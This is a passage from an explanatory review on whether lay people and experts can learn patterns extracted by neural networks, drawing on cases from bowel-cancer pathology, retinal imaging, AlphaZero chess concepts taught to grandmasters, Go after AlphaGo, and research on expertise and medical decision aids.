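At about the same time, pathologists in Germany described almost the same pattern without using a neural network and called it SARIFA ("Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas"). *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* explains that a bowel tumour counts as positive if at least five tumour cells directly touch fat cells, with no supporting or inflamed tissue between them. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* compares the two features and treats them as independent discoveries that reflect the same biology.

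This makes it more likely that TAF reflects something real about the disease, rather than a peculiarity of one hospital's slides. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, combined results from 5,932 patients in seven groups. After adjustment for other risk factors, patients with SARIFA died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of those without it (95% range 1.55 to 2.01). Several of the studies come from the research group that introduced SARIFA, but studies from Finland and the Netherlands found the same association.

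The discovery of SARIFA also weakens the case that pathologists needed a machine to learn about this pattern. The human definition may even be easier to apply, because pathologists judge SARIFA present or absent by a stated threshold, whereas people learn TAF from pictures and then have to judge its extent. Reported κ values for SARIFA in bowel cancer range from 0.77 to 0.917, compared with 0.69 for widespread TAF. These figures come from different slides and pathologists, so they can't show which feature is easier to learn. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning pathologists to learn one or the other and testing everyone on the same patients.

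The two definitions also differ on small amounts. One spot of contact makes a tumour SARIFA-positive, while the Italian study found no added risk when TAF appeared in only one place. But that group had only 26 patients, and the 95% range for their relative death rate was 0.46 to 1.78. That range includes the 1.53 that Reitsam and colleagues report for SARIFA and deaths from any cause, so the results don't contradict each other.

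### Clinical use and later studies

Even if doctors can see a feature and it predicts survival, looking for it may not benefit patients. All the SARIFA studies that Reitsam and colleagues reviewed were retrospective. The reviewers write that trained pathologists could easily add the check to their normal work, but they call for prospective studies, which follow new patients, to determine whether it is useful. One population study suggests that chemotherapy helps SARIFA-positive patients more than others, but the difference in benefit was not statistically significant, so it would be premature to choose treatments on this basis.

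Google researchers and others have since used the clustering method to predict whether bowel cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. In *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, Krogue, Azizi and colleagues (2023) selected five groups of patches that added information to standard measures. At an outside hospital, these five features raised the AUC from 0.716 to 0.740, a modest gain whose 95% range just includes zero.

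An early version of Krogue and colleagues' model gave higher risk scores to slides scanned after a certain date, because most of the slides from patients whose cancer had not spread happened to have been scanned earlier. Krogue and colleagues checked the scanning records and the slides themselves but could not find what had changed, so they removed the earlier slides from training. A network can evidently pick up differences that experts can't see even when they know where to look, and a lesson based on this one would have taught pathologists nothing about the disease.

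The Vancouver group has moved from healthy eyes to eyes damaged by diabetes, where differences between men and women could matter for diagnosis. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained two networks to identify the sex of diabetic patients, with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. They matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease, so the networks could not rely on those differences. Heat maps highlighted the central retina in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers suggest that women may be at higher risk of swelling in the central retina, and men may be at higher risk of an advanced form of the disease in which new vessels grow.

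These ideas are at the same stage as the 14 hypotheses in the earlier experiment. The 2025 study did not measure the suspected differences in new photographs or train anyone to recognise them. Only five of the original 14 passed two rounds of measurement, so it is too early to teach the new hypotheses to doctors.

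## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

Unlike the eye doctors in Vancouver, who had no method of their own for telling men's retinas from women's, chess grandmasters have practised choosing moves for most of their lives. They have to weigh a machine's ideas against habits that already work very well. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They taught them ideas taken from AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself.

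AlphaZero was trained without human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from its network's activations, the numbers the network's units produce when it processes a position. In work first released as a preprint in 2023, Schut and colleagues searched those activations for ideas that human players don't already have.

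### Finding a concept in the network

AlphaZero's neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and its search follows the promising moves further ahead. Schut and colleagues used the search records to pair the best line of play from a position with an inferior one, then looked for a direction in the network's activations that separates the two. They call such a direction a concept.

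The layers they studied have 16,384 units each, so a layer's activations for one position form a list *z* of 16,384 numbers. A concept is a list *v* of the same length. Multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results gives the position's score on the concept, written *v* · *z*. The basic problem is:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁

subject to *v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) for every step *t* up to *T*

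Here *z*⁺(*t*) is the list of activations after *t* moves of the better line, and *z*⁻(*t*) is the same for the worse line. Each constraint requires the better line's position after *t* moves to score at least as high on the concept as the worse line's. The quantity ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries. Keeping it small pushes most entries to zero, so the concept involves few units.

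Suppose a layer had only three units, with activations of (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) in the better line and (0.3, 0.4, 0.5) in the worse one. The concept (1, 0, 0) gives scores of 0.9 and 0.3, which satisfies the constraint. So does (1, 1, 0), with scores of 1.1 and 0.7, but the method selects (1, 0, 0) because its entries add up to 1 instead of 2. Taken literally, the formula would give (0, 0, 0), which satisfies every constraint and whose entries add up to 0. A working version has to exclude that answer, for example by requiring the better line's score to be higher by a minimum margin.

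The researchers adapt the constraints in several ways:

- They add worse lines that branch off later. A line that follows the best play for two moves and then goes wrong must also score no higher than the best line. This reduces noise and makes it less likely that *v* mixes several ideas.
- If a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality, because the better line should then contain less of the concept.
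- If the concept matters only for the side whose plan it is, they apply the constraints to every second position.
- They leave out pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary.

One starting position gives far fewer constraints than *v* has numbers, so many directions will satisfy them, including some that fit only that position. Satisfying the constraints also doesn't prove that the network uses the direction to choose its moves. Schut and colleagues searched for other positions in which the same *v* meets all the constraints. They call these positions *prototypes* and later gave some of them to the grandmasters as puzzles.

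To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers concentrated on positions from its games where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker.

### Teaching the concept to another network first

Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another network could learn. This *teachability* filter uses an earlier saved version of AlphaZero as the student. For each concept, they chose the latest version that still picked the final AlphaZero's favourite move in fewer than 20% of the test positions. They then trained it on some of the concept's prototypes to minimise:

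loss = Σ KL(π_teacher(*x*), π_student(*x*))

Each π gives a network's probabilities for the possible moves in position *x*. KL measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. After training, the researchers counted how often the student picked the teacher's most probable move in prototypes it had not seen. They trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games to show how much any lesson from a stronger player would help.

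Students that trained on prototypes learned much more than students that trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. But they also did better than the comparison students when tested on random positions, so they may have learned more about chess in general from the prototypes, as well as one particular concept. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

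The student network may not be a good stand-in for a human student. It has the same design as its teacher and has been through part of the same training, so it may already have most of the internal features that the concept combines. It also trains on its examples 50 times, while a grandmaster sees four puzzles per concept, reasons about them, and has firm opinions about what a good move looks like. In Patil and colleagues' experiment with lines, the examples closest to the boundary would have suited a learner with unlimited recall, but people did worst with them.

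The filter can still discard directions that contain nothing transferable. We don't know whether it also selects the concepts that are easiest for people to learn, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that passed it. Adding a few rejected concepts to the human study would have tested this.

### Comparing the concept with human games

The *novelty* filter tests whether a concept is harder to build from human games than from AlphaZero's. The researchers ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and extracted a set of basic directions from each collection of activations. They then reconstructed the concept as closely as possible from *k* directions of each kind:

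novelty = min over β of ‖*v* − Σ β_*i* *u*_*i*(human)‖² − min over γ of ‖*v* − Σ γ_*i* *u*_*i*(AlphaZero)‖²

The *u*'s are the basic directions, and β and γ are the amounts of each that give the closest match. If the best mixture of human directions leaves an error of 0.40 and the best mixture of AlphaZero directions leaves 0.35, the novelty score is 0.05. A concept passed if its score was positive for every value of *k* the researchers tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

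The network's activations also support the idea that AlphaZero's games contain something that grandmasters' games don't. In one late layer, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games. In the layer that proposes moves, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544.

Passing the filter is only weak evidence that a concept is new, though. The score can be positive but tiny, and the comparison may favour AlphaZero's directions because the concepts came from its own games. Human games also don't show everything grandmasters understand, since a player may know a plan well but rarely get a chance to use it. Schut and colleagues accept that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones, but argue that it can still be new in the kinds of position where AlphaZero applies it.

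### Four grandmasters before and after

A post on the chess site Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The published scores are anonymous.

Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then went through AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, which showed its main line and some alternatives. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last phases, and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. Each player had a different set of concepts because the researchers didn't know in advance which ones people could learn and wanted to try as many as possible.

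An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 points |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 points |

(The article gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, which doesn't match the scores.)

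All four grandmasters improved, but the sample is small. If we treat every puzzle as independent and equally difficult, chance would produce a difference as large as the overall one in about 1 in 50 experiments. Much of the gain comes from Grandmaster 1, who solved no puzzles at first and so could not have scored lower the second time. The other three together went from solving 33% of puzzles to 49%, and chance would produce a difference that large in about 1 in 7 experiments.

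When the researchers compared concepts, scores rose on eight of the 13, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. They report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. By the usual formula, 13 changes with this pattern must have a standard error of at least 0.32. At 0.32, the 95% range for the average gain would still be above zero, running from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles. These results also can't show which concepts people learned, because with only four puzzles before and four after, a change of one puzzle in either direction means very little.

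### A bishop that goes to e3 by way of g5

In one puzzle, White is to make the ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural choice that brings a piece into play and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 instead. If Black attacks it by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, the bishop retreats to e3. It ends up where the grandmaster put it, but Black's pawn is now on h6, which leaves Black's king less safe.

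In AlphaZero's main line, Black castles, the players exchange knights, and White's queen captures a pawn in the centre. Black then moves a knight so that a bishop attacks the queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight. Black takes the queen and White takes the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up nine points for a knight and a bishop worth six, and has no immediate checkmate to justify it. Yet White stands better and can keep improving the position of the other pieces. With Black's pawn still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose.

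Provoking a pawn to move is a familiar idea, but Schut and colleagues consider its use here, to prepare a long-term queen sacrifice, to be new. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster called that pawn advance "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before studying the solutions and two of the four afterwards.

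The Lichess blogger doubts that players who miss the bishop move lack a concept. He argues that strong players often know an idea and see it in a position, but reject it because they overlook a critical move later in the line. Moving the bishop to g5 makes sense only if you see that the queen sacrifice works, or judge that a pawn on h6 will weaken Black's later attack on that side. On this view, AlphaZero found the move because it calculates better.

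That is a good objection to calling the ideas superhuman knowledge, but it doesn't easily explain the improvement. Studying a dozen solutions is unlikely to make a world champion calculate much better. If the gain is real, the players probably changed which moves they took seriously. They may have done so because they learned the concepts or because they came to expect strange moves.

### Learning the concept or expecting a surprise

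The puzzles came from positions where even a slightly weaker AlphaZero preferred a different move, so the obvious answer was probably often wrong. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player could do better on every concept just by distrusting the first move that came to mind. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that top players routinely look for hidden ideas, so such prompting should affect them less than weaker players. This is plausible, but they did not measure it, and the grandmasters' comments suggest that AlphaZero's ideas were stranger than the ones they normally consider.

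The study has no control group, so it can't separate the two explanations. For the student networks, the control was to train some of them on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Some grandmasters could have studied random positions too. Even with only four players, each could have studied solutions for half of their concepts and then taken new puzzles on all of them. Practice and a general preference for unusual moves would raise scores on both halves, while learning particular concepts would raise them more on the studied half.

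Puzzle difficulty is another possible explanation. The puzzles were allocated at random, but there were so few that the later ones could well have been easier by chance. If half of the players had taken the two sets in the opposite order, differences in difficulty would have tended to cancel out, but this would have required at least two players to share the same concepts. Schut and colleagues also say that overthinking may have affected scores. They call the study preliminary and the result a proof of concept, and say that statistical conclusions will need a larger study.

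Scoring answers by their agreement with AlphaZero measures fidelity, so a player who found a different but equally good move would get no credit. AlphaZero is strong enough that its choice is good evidence about the best move, but the study didn't check whether the players' other answers were worse. It also didn't check whether the players used the ideas in later games.

The players saw only moves, so we also can't tell what they learned. Schut and colleagues chose this method because puzzles are a normal way to teach chess and because a bad verbal explanation could have hindered learning. They found the concepts hard to name without oversimplifying them. They describe one roughly as "piece manoeuvres that span the board". They also drew a graph that linked the bishop-and-queen concept to the known concepts of gaining space and recapturing pieces. A player couldn't use either description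 to choose a move. In Brinkmann and colleagues' reward networks, lay people also learned from moves alone, but many could state the strategy afterwards because it fitted into a sentence.

Only grandmasters took part because the researchers suspected that people need to be at the frontier of chess knowledge to learn ideas from beyond it, and that other players might need a different kind of teaching. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a follow-up that teaches AlphaZero's concepts to club players or adds a control group. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that few researchers have used superhuman chess programs to teach people. Its system selects puzzles that should help a player improve, but does not extract new concepts.

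*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) uses a design better suited to testing explanations. All participants saw recommended moves while they practised. One group got no explanations, another got placebo explanations, and a third got explanations they could act on. All three groups then took test puzzles. But the lessons covered forks and pins, which are standard beginner tactics, and the researchers wrote the explanations themselves. Using this design with AlphaZero's concepts would first require putting them into words.

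### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Professional players of the board game Go have had much longer to learn from superhuman programs. AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play one of its most famous moves, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. A similar program became available to the public in 2017, and human players' moves have since become much more like the programs'.

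Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. To judge each move, they used a superhuman program to generate 58 billion alternative game patterns and compared their win rates with those of the moves played. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to leave traditional strategies and explore.

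The timing fits this explanation. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players' moves, summarises earlier work on Go by Choi and colleagues. They found that the quality of moves stayed fairly stable until a free program appeared in early 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

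The same article mentions a natural experiment from another earlier study, in which Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This makes it less likely that professionals were getting better anyway. However, access was not randomly assigned, and military service may have affected the soldiers' play in other ways, for example by leaving them less time to practise.

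Even if access to the programs caused the whole improvement, we can't attribute it to learning a rule. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* says that the programs are now used everywhere in serious study, for teaching and for reviewing games. A professional can use one to memorise openings, find mistakes in a recent game, prepare for an opponent or test a new idea. Nobody recorded which of these each player did, or compared players who learned a stated principle with players who studied the same games without it.

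The measures don't separate copying from understanding either. Because a program judges the moves, players who copy a similar program will usually score better. A copied move can also count as new if no professional has played it before. A player who has memorised the program's reply to a common opening will play the same move as one who understands why it works, until an opponent does something unexpected.

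## What decides whether a rule that lay people learn also works for experts

Nobody taught AlphaZero's concepts to ordinary players, so the grandmaster study can't show whether experts learn a machine's ideas better or worse than other people. The retinal experiment compared sizeable groups of professionals and lay people, and both groups improved by about the same amount. The result may differ for other rules. Psychologists and medical researchers have studied several factors that could help or hinder experts, but mostly with ordinary lessons, chess problems and statistical checklists.

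### Cues that are new to the profession

Practice mainly improves people's judgement of the cues they practise on. If no one in a profession uses a cue, its members have no practice in judging it and no habits that interfere with learning it. They should start at the same level as lay people and gain about as much from a lesson. The ophthalmologists did both, but they learned only features that were new to them. To show that novelty explains why they matched lay people, researchers would also have to teach a feature that ophthalmologists already use and find that they start ahead of lay people.

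A new cue may still favour experts if it resembles something they know. *The Expertise of Perception* (Tanaka and Philibert, 2022) describes how experts see finer distinctions than other people. A bird expert, for example, sees a chipping sparrow where most people see a bird. This skill sometimes extends to unfamiliar objects in related fields. But the ophthalmologists' years of looking at blood vessels gave them no advantage, perhaps because the features were so weak.

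Researchers also need to check that a cue is new to experts. Experts' decisions before training are a better guide than their own explanations, since some experts, like the chick sexers, can't say how they decide. For example, if doctors suspect disease more often when the cue is present, even among patients who all turn out to be healthy, they already respond to the cue or to something that goes with it.

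### Habits that conflict with the rule

Learning one thing can make it harder to learn another, which psychologists call *negative transfer*. If the females of some breed of chicken had the round bead, a novice could learn this in a minute, but a sexer who has sorted millions of chicks the other way would have to suppress her first response to every bird. With a rule like this, lay people should do better than experts at first.

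A milder conflict arises when experts know a solution that works and therefore overlook a better one. This is called the *Einstellung* effect, after a German word for a mental set. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked the eye movements of expert and novice chess players. Each problem had a familiar move in one region of the board and the best move in another. When the familiar move was good but not the best, the experts and novices who chose it kept looking at it throughout the trial. Some experts found the best move and gradually looked away from the familiar one. When the familiar move was a blunder, all of the experts and most of the novices rejected it.

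Expertise therefore helped players avoid a bad habit more reliably than a fairly good one. A profession's existing cues are probably fairly good, or it would have dropped them, so experts may find it harder to adopt an extracted rule that slightly improves on those cues than one that exposes an outright mistake.

Experts' habits of attention may add to the problem. According to *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information*, expert chess players look more at the pieces that matter for the best move than intermediate players do, and the difference appears within their first five glances at the board. That speed helps when the important information is where it usually is, but a new rule may depend on a part of the picture that experts have learned to skip.

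These findings may overstate the difficulty, because the players had to discover the better move themselves, while a lesson would point it out. Lay people can also have habits that conflict with a rule, as players of the kitchen game did after only two rounds. The prediction that experts will gain less from a rule that conflicts with their habits is an inference, because nobody appears to have taught experts both an extracted rule that agrees with their habits and one that conflicts with them.

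### Knowledge that helps people learn the rule, or changes it

Experts also have words for many details that lay people don't notice. In an experiment that Tanaka and Philibert describe, Tanaka and Taylor asked people with at least ten years' experience of either birds or dogs to list the features of both. Outside their field, participants listed many more features for a general category, such as "dog", than for a particular breed. In their own field, they listed as many distinctive features for a particular kind as for the general category. Many of these were visible details, such as the ring around a robin's eye.

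A rule that uses details experts already recognise should be easier for them to learn. To recognise tumour cells next to fat, a lay person has to learn what tumour cells look like, what fat looks like and how close they must be, while a pathologist only has to learn the combination. Kalyuga explains in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* that experienced people can handle several pieces of information as a single unit, which leaves more working memory for the rest of a task.

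But knowledge can also lead experts to replace a rule with a more familiar one. The two pathologists who learned the tumour feature seem to have done something like this. Replacing a rule this way lowers its fidelity but could raise or lower its validity.

Testing people on their recall of what they were shown may also underrate how much experts have learned. Kalyuga, Rikers and Paas (2012), in *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance*, note that medical students sometimes recall specific cases better than experienced doctors do. It is therefore safer to test decisions on new cases.

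### Explanations that help novices and hinder experts

A teaching method that works better than another for novices can work worse for people who know more. Psychologists call this the *expertise reversal effect*. Oksa, Kalyuga and Chandler demonstrated it in *Expertise reversal effect in using explanatory notes for readers of Shakespearean text* (2009), using a 22-line speech from *Othello*. Some readers saw only the original, and others also saw a modern English explanation under each line.

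In the first experiment, the researchers split 20 Sydney school students who didn't know the play into two groups of ten with the same average pre-test score, 2.2 out of 8. The students read the speech for seven minutes and then answered ten questions about it. Those given explanations found the text easier and understood it better. When the researchers gave the same material to Shakespeare experts, those with explanations did worse than those without them. Kalyuga reports that these experts found the reading more demanding because they couldn't help checking the explanations against their own interpretations.

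The Shakespeare study tested lay readers and experts in separate experiments, while *The Effects of Temporal Contiguity and Expertise on Acquisition of Tactical Movements* reports a single experiment with both groups. Its published statistics imply that 20 novices and 17 experts took part. They learned tactical movements from five kinds of presentation and then had to recall them. Novices did best when the parts of a presentation came at the same time. The effect of presentation depended on expertise, *F*(4, 140) = 13.28, *p* < 0.001, and this interaction accounted for about 27% of the variation left after removing the average effects of presentation and expertise. Such a result shows that the choice of method affects the two groups differently, but it can't alone show that the methods rank in a different order for each group, because one group may be more sensitive to the same differences.

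Several findings limit what the reversal effect can predict about professionals. Kalyuga stresses that "expertise" in this research means knowledge of a narrow task, which may fall well short of professional expertise. Extra help can also stop working without becoming harmful, as in one study he cites, where prompts improved university students' learning journals early in a course but made no difference to learning later. *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy* cites research in which advanced learners still benefited from worked examples of legal or clinical cases, possibly because such skills take longer to acquire. In the circuit trial, the short expert-written explanations seemed to help only the people who started out stronger. Learners may need some knowledge to benefit from a brief explanation, and much more before it hinders them.

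No one has tested expertise reversal with an extracted rule, but the research suggests giving experts a shorter lesson that leaves out what they already know. How they practise may matter too. Kalyuga, Rikers and Paas report that in sport, novices performed well when they had to concentrate on their technique or on accuracy, while these conditions hindered experts, who did better when they had to be quick. Having to check a rule step by step might similarly disrupt a professional's fluent routine.

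Krusche cites a study in *Can we improve how we learn?* in which novices found experts' abstract instructions harder to follow than other novices' concrete ones, although the abstract instructions prepared them better for a related task. If lay people and experts receive the same lesson and one group gains less from it, the wording may be the cause.

### Experts who already have the information

Experts can learn a valid rule perfectly without making better decisions. *Cardiac examination and the effect of dual-processing instruction in a cardiopulmonary simulator* may describe an example. The researchers used "dual-processing" instruction, which encourages people to balance their first impression with a deliberate search for features. This instruction had helped complete novices in earlier studies, but the paper reports no overall effect among medical trainees, even the least experienced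 of whom could have spent up to 100 hours examining hearts. The researchers suggest that many trainees already reasoned this way, since those with and without the instruction identified similar numbers of features.

We can calculate how much a rule could add. Suppose an expert's own judgement has a *d′* of *d*₁ and the rule has a *d′* of *d*₂. Among cases that belong to the same category, the two have a correlation of *r*. If both are normally distributed, the best way of combining them gives:

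*d′* = √[(*d*₁² + *d*₂² − 2*r* *d*₁*d*₂) / (1 − *r*²)]

Suppose the expert's *d*₁ is 1.5 and the rule's *d*₂ is 0.8. The table shows how accurately people judge one case at a time when both categories are equally common.

| Person | Without the rule | With the rule, perfectly learned |
|---|---|---|
| Lay person who can only guess | 50% | 66% |
| Expert whose judgement is unrelated to the rule (*r* = 0) | 77% | 80% |
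| Expert whose judgement overlaps with it (*r* = 0.53) | 77% | 77% |

The benefit disappears when *r* equals *d*₂/*d*₁ (here 0.8/1.5, or 0.53). At that point, the expert's judgement already includes everything useful in the rule. Even with no overlap, the expert gains only three points from a rule that gives the lay person 16. An experiment large enough to detect the lay person's gain could easily miss the expert's.

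### Conditions at work

Professionals also see different proportions of cases than most experiments use, since a typical test draws half of its cases from each category. Suppose a rule catches 80% of diseased cases and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones. If half of the cases are diseased, 80% of the flagged cases are diseased. In screening, however, only 1% might be. Among 10,000 people, the rule would then flag 80 with the disease and 1,980 without it, so fewer than 4% of the flagged cases would be diseased. A doctor who knows how rare the disease is may sensibly ignore most of these flags, and so appear not to have learned the rule even if she can recognise the feature as well as anyone.

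Whole slides are also harder to judge than single image patches because they give more chances for a false alarm. A person might wrongly see the feature in 10% of patches that lack it. If a slide contains 20 separate regions, none with the feature, and errors are independent, this person has an 88% chance of at least one false alarm. Experts may know which regions to disregard, so lay people should lose more accuracy than experts in moving from patches to whole slides.

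Under time pressure, experts would probably tend to fall back on their old habits, which need no effort, instead of applying a new rule they still have to think about. This is an inference from what psychologists know about practised skills.

Unlike lay participants, professionals also answer for their mistakes. MDedge's *Defensive Medicine Factors Into Cardiac Admissions* reports a survey at two New York hospitals, in which many emergency physicians gave more weight to legal concerns than to the actual risk when deciding whether to admit patients with possible heart trouble. Such a doctor might learn that a patient's risk is low and admit him anyway. Good evidence that the rule works for patients like hers would give her a reason to trust it and a defence if it failed, but recognizing the feature accurately in a test would not.

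### A heart formula that doctors may have learned by hearing about it

Hospitals have tested statistical aids under these conditions for decades. Green and Mehr (1997), in *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?*, studied a formula that estimates the probability that a patient's heart is short of blood. It uses seven findings, each present or absent, from the patient's history and the trace of the heart's electrical activity (ECG). The estimates range from 4%, for a patient with none of these findings, to 90%. In two earlier trials, doctors who could choose whether to use such aids mostly didn't. According to Hagen (1997), in *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, the formula's original version required a programmable calculator.

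Green and Mehr worked with residents (doctors in specialist training) at a 100-bed rural hospital in the United States. The residents had to decide whether a patient with a suspected heart problem should go to the coronary care unit or to an ordinary bed with a heart monitor. In November 1987, Green explained the formula at a departmental conference and showed that earlier residents had used the unit very heavily. From July 1988, the researchers handed out pocket cards with the formula's probabilities, took them away after a week, and repeated this for a year.

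| Period | What the residents had | Patients | Sent to the coronary care unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1984 to September 1985 | Nothing | 108 | 90% |
| January to June 1988 | An explanation of the formula | 50 | 56% |
| July 1988 to June 1989 | Cards this week | 30 | 57% |
| July 1988 to June 1989 | No cards this week | 59 | 53% |
| July to December 1989 | Cards withdrawn | 45 | 64% |

The cards made no clear difference, because use of the unit had already fallen before anyone received one. From 1988 on, the residents' decisions predicted heart attacks about as accurately as the formula did at its best cutoff. In the year of the trial, 13 of the 15 patients who had heart attacks went to the unit on admission, while more than half of the other patients did not. In the first period, at least 73 of the 84 patients without a heart attack had gone there.

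Green and Mehr suggest that the residents learned which findings to look at. Doctors often pay attention to findings that predict little, whereas the formula uses seven that its developers selected from 57 candidates. In interviews, residents couldn't recall the probabilities, but they could name the findings even months after the project ended. They wouldn't have needed the probabilities to do well, because two simple rules performed about as well as the full formula on these patients. One counts the findings and sends a patient to the unit if more than two are present. The other does so if a particular part of the ECG is abnormal, or if chest pain is the main complaint and there is one further finding.

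If this explanation is right, doctors can learn a model's cues from a short talk and use them in ordinary practice without the model. A trial that compares decisions with and without the model on display would then miss most of the benefit, because doctors in the control condition would already have learned the cues.

But the decline may have had other causes. There are no figures for the two years before the conference, so use of the unit may have started to fall earlier, and new residents had replaced many of the old ones. Colleagues also questioned unnecessary admissions at later conferences, and Hagen thinks this informal feedback helped make the lesson work. Private doctors at the same hospital kept using the unit at about the old rate, which makes a general trend less likely, though they may have differed from the residents in other ways.

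The figures also can't show whether the residents became better at distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Someone who sends 90% of patients to the unit will catch nearly every heart attack, even with poor judgement. The residents may have already known the right cues and only become less cautious, which would change their cutoff but not their *d′*. Asking each resident to estimate every patient's risk before and after the conference would have separated these explanations. Residents are also still in training, so even a clear result wouldn't show how specialists with 20 years of habits would respond.

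### Which predictions have evidence behind them

| Factor | Prediction for experts, compared with lay people | Best evidence | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cue is new to the profession | Same starting level and similar gain | The retinal experiment | Tested once with machine-derived features, without a familiar cue for comparison |
| The rule conflicts with habits | Slower or smaller gain | Sheridan and Reingold's chess problems | Inferred, as nobody taught the players a rule |
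| Experts have relevant words and knowledge | Faster learning, but a risk of changing the rule | Bird and dog experts, and two pathologists | Mostly inferred |
| The lesson explains what experts know | Smaller gain, or harm | Oksa and colleagues' notes on Shakespeare | Tested with ordinary lessons, inferred for extracted rules |
| Experts already use equivalent information | Little or no gain | Medical trainees in the heart simulator | Follows from the arithmetic, but researchers inferred it as the cause in the trainees |
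| Working conditions differ from the test | Recognition may not change decisions, though experts should cope better with whole cases | Trials of heart formulas, and a survey on legal concerns | Partly tested with statistical aids, without lay comparison groups |

Several factors can affect the same rule in opposite ways. A pathologist may recognise a new feature quickly because she knows the tissue, but gain little from it because her usual grading already reflects most of what the feature predicts.

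### An experiment with lay people and experts

Testing whether a result transfers to experts requires one experiment with four groups. Researchers would recruit lay people and experts, then randomly assign half of each to study examples with the rule and half to study the same examples without it. Everyone would take a pre-test before training, then judge new professional cases without help right after training and again several weeks later.

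Comparing separate studies is a poor substitute for testing lay people and experts in the same study. *Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation* reports results that differ from those of an earlier study of the same two training methods. Its participants were mostly first-year students, while those in the earlier study were graduates training as teachers. The difference in knowledge might explain the disagreement, but so might any other difference between the studies.

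Researchers can't randomly assign people to be experts, so even within one experiment, professionals may be older, better educated or more motivated than lay participants. Tanaka and Taylor tested bird experts on dogs and dog experts on birds, so that each person was an expert in one task and a novice in the other. Similarly, researchers could teach both ophthalmologists and pathologists one rule about retinas and one about tumours. Doctors aren't complete lay people in each other's fields, so a group without medical training would still be useful.

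Job titles also only roughly indicate what people know. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* recommends assessing learners' stage of development instead of relying on their year of training. In this experiment, the pre-test should measure both how accurate people's decisions are and how closely those decisions already follow the rule.

Some professional cases will be too hard for lay people, whatever rule they have learned. A test that moves from single features to whole cases would show where each group starts to fail. Experts see new cases at work before the delayed test and lay people don't, so the two groups' results are harder to compare. Experts who studied only examples also see new cases, so they make a fair control group as long as nobody tells them the rule. If colleagues are likely to discuss the rule, as Green and Mehr's residents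 could have, researchers should assign whole hospitals to one kind of training or the other.

### Comparing two learning gains

Invented results for the immediate test might look like this:

| | Examples only | Examples and rule | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 56% | 68% | 12 points |
| Experts | 71% | 74% | 3 points |

The *group-by-training interaction* is the difference between the two learning gains:

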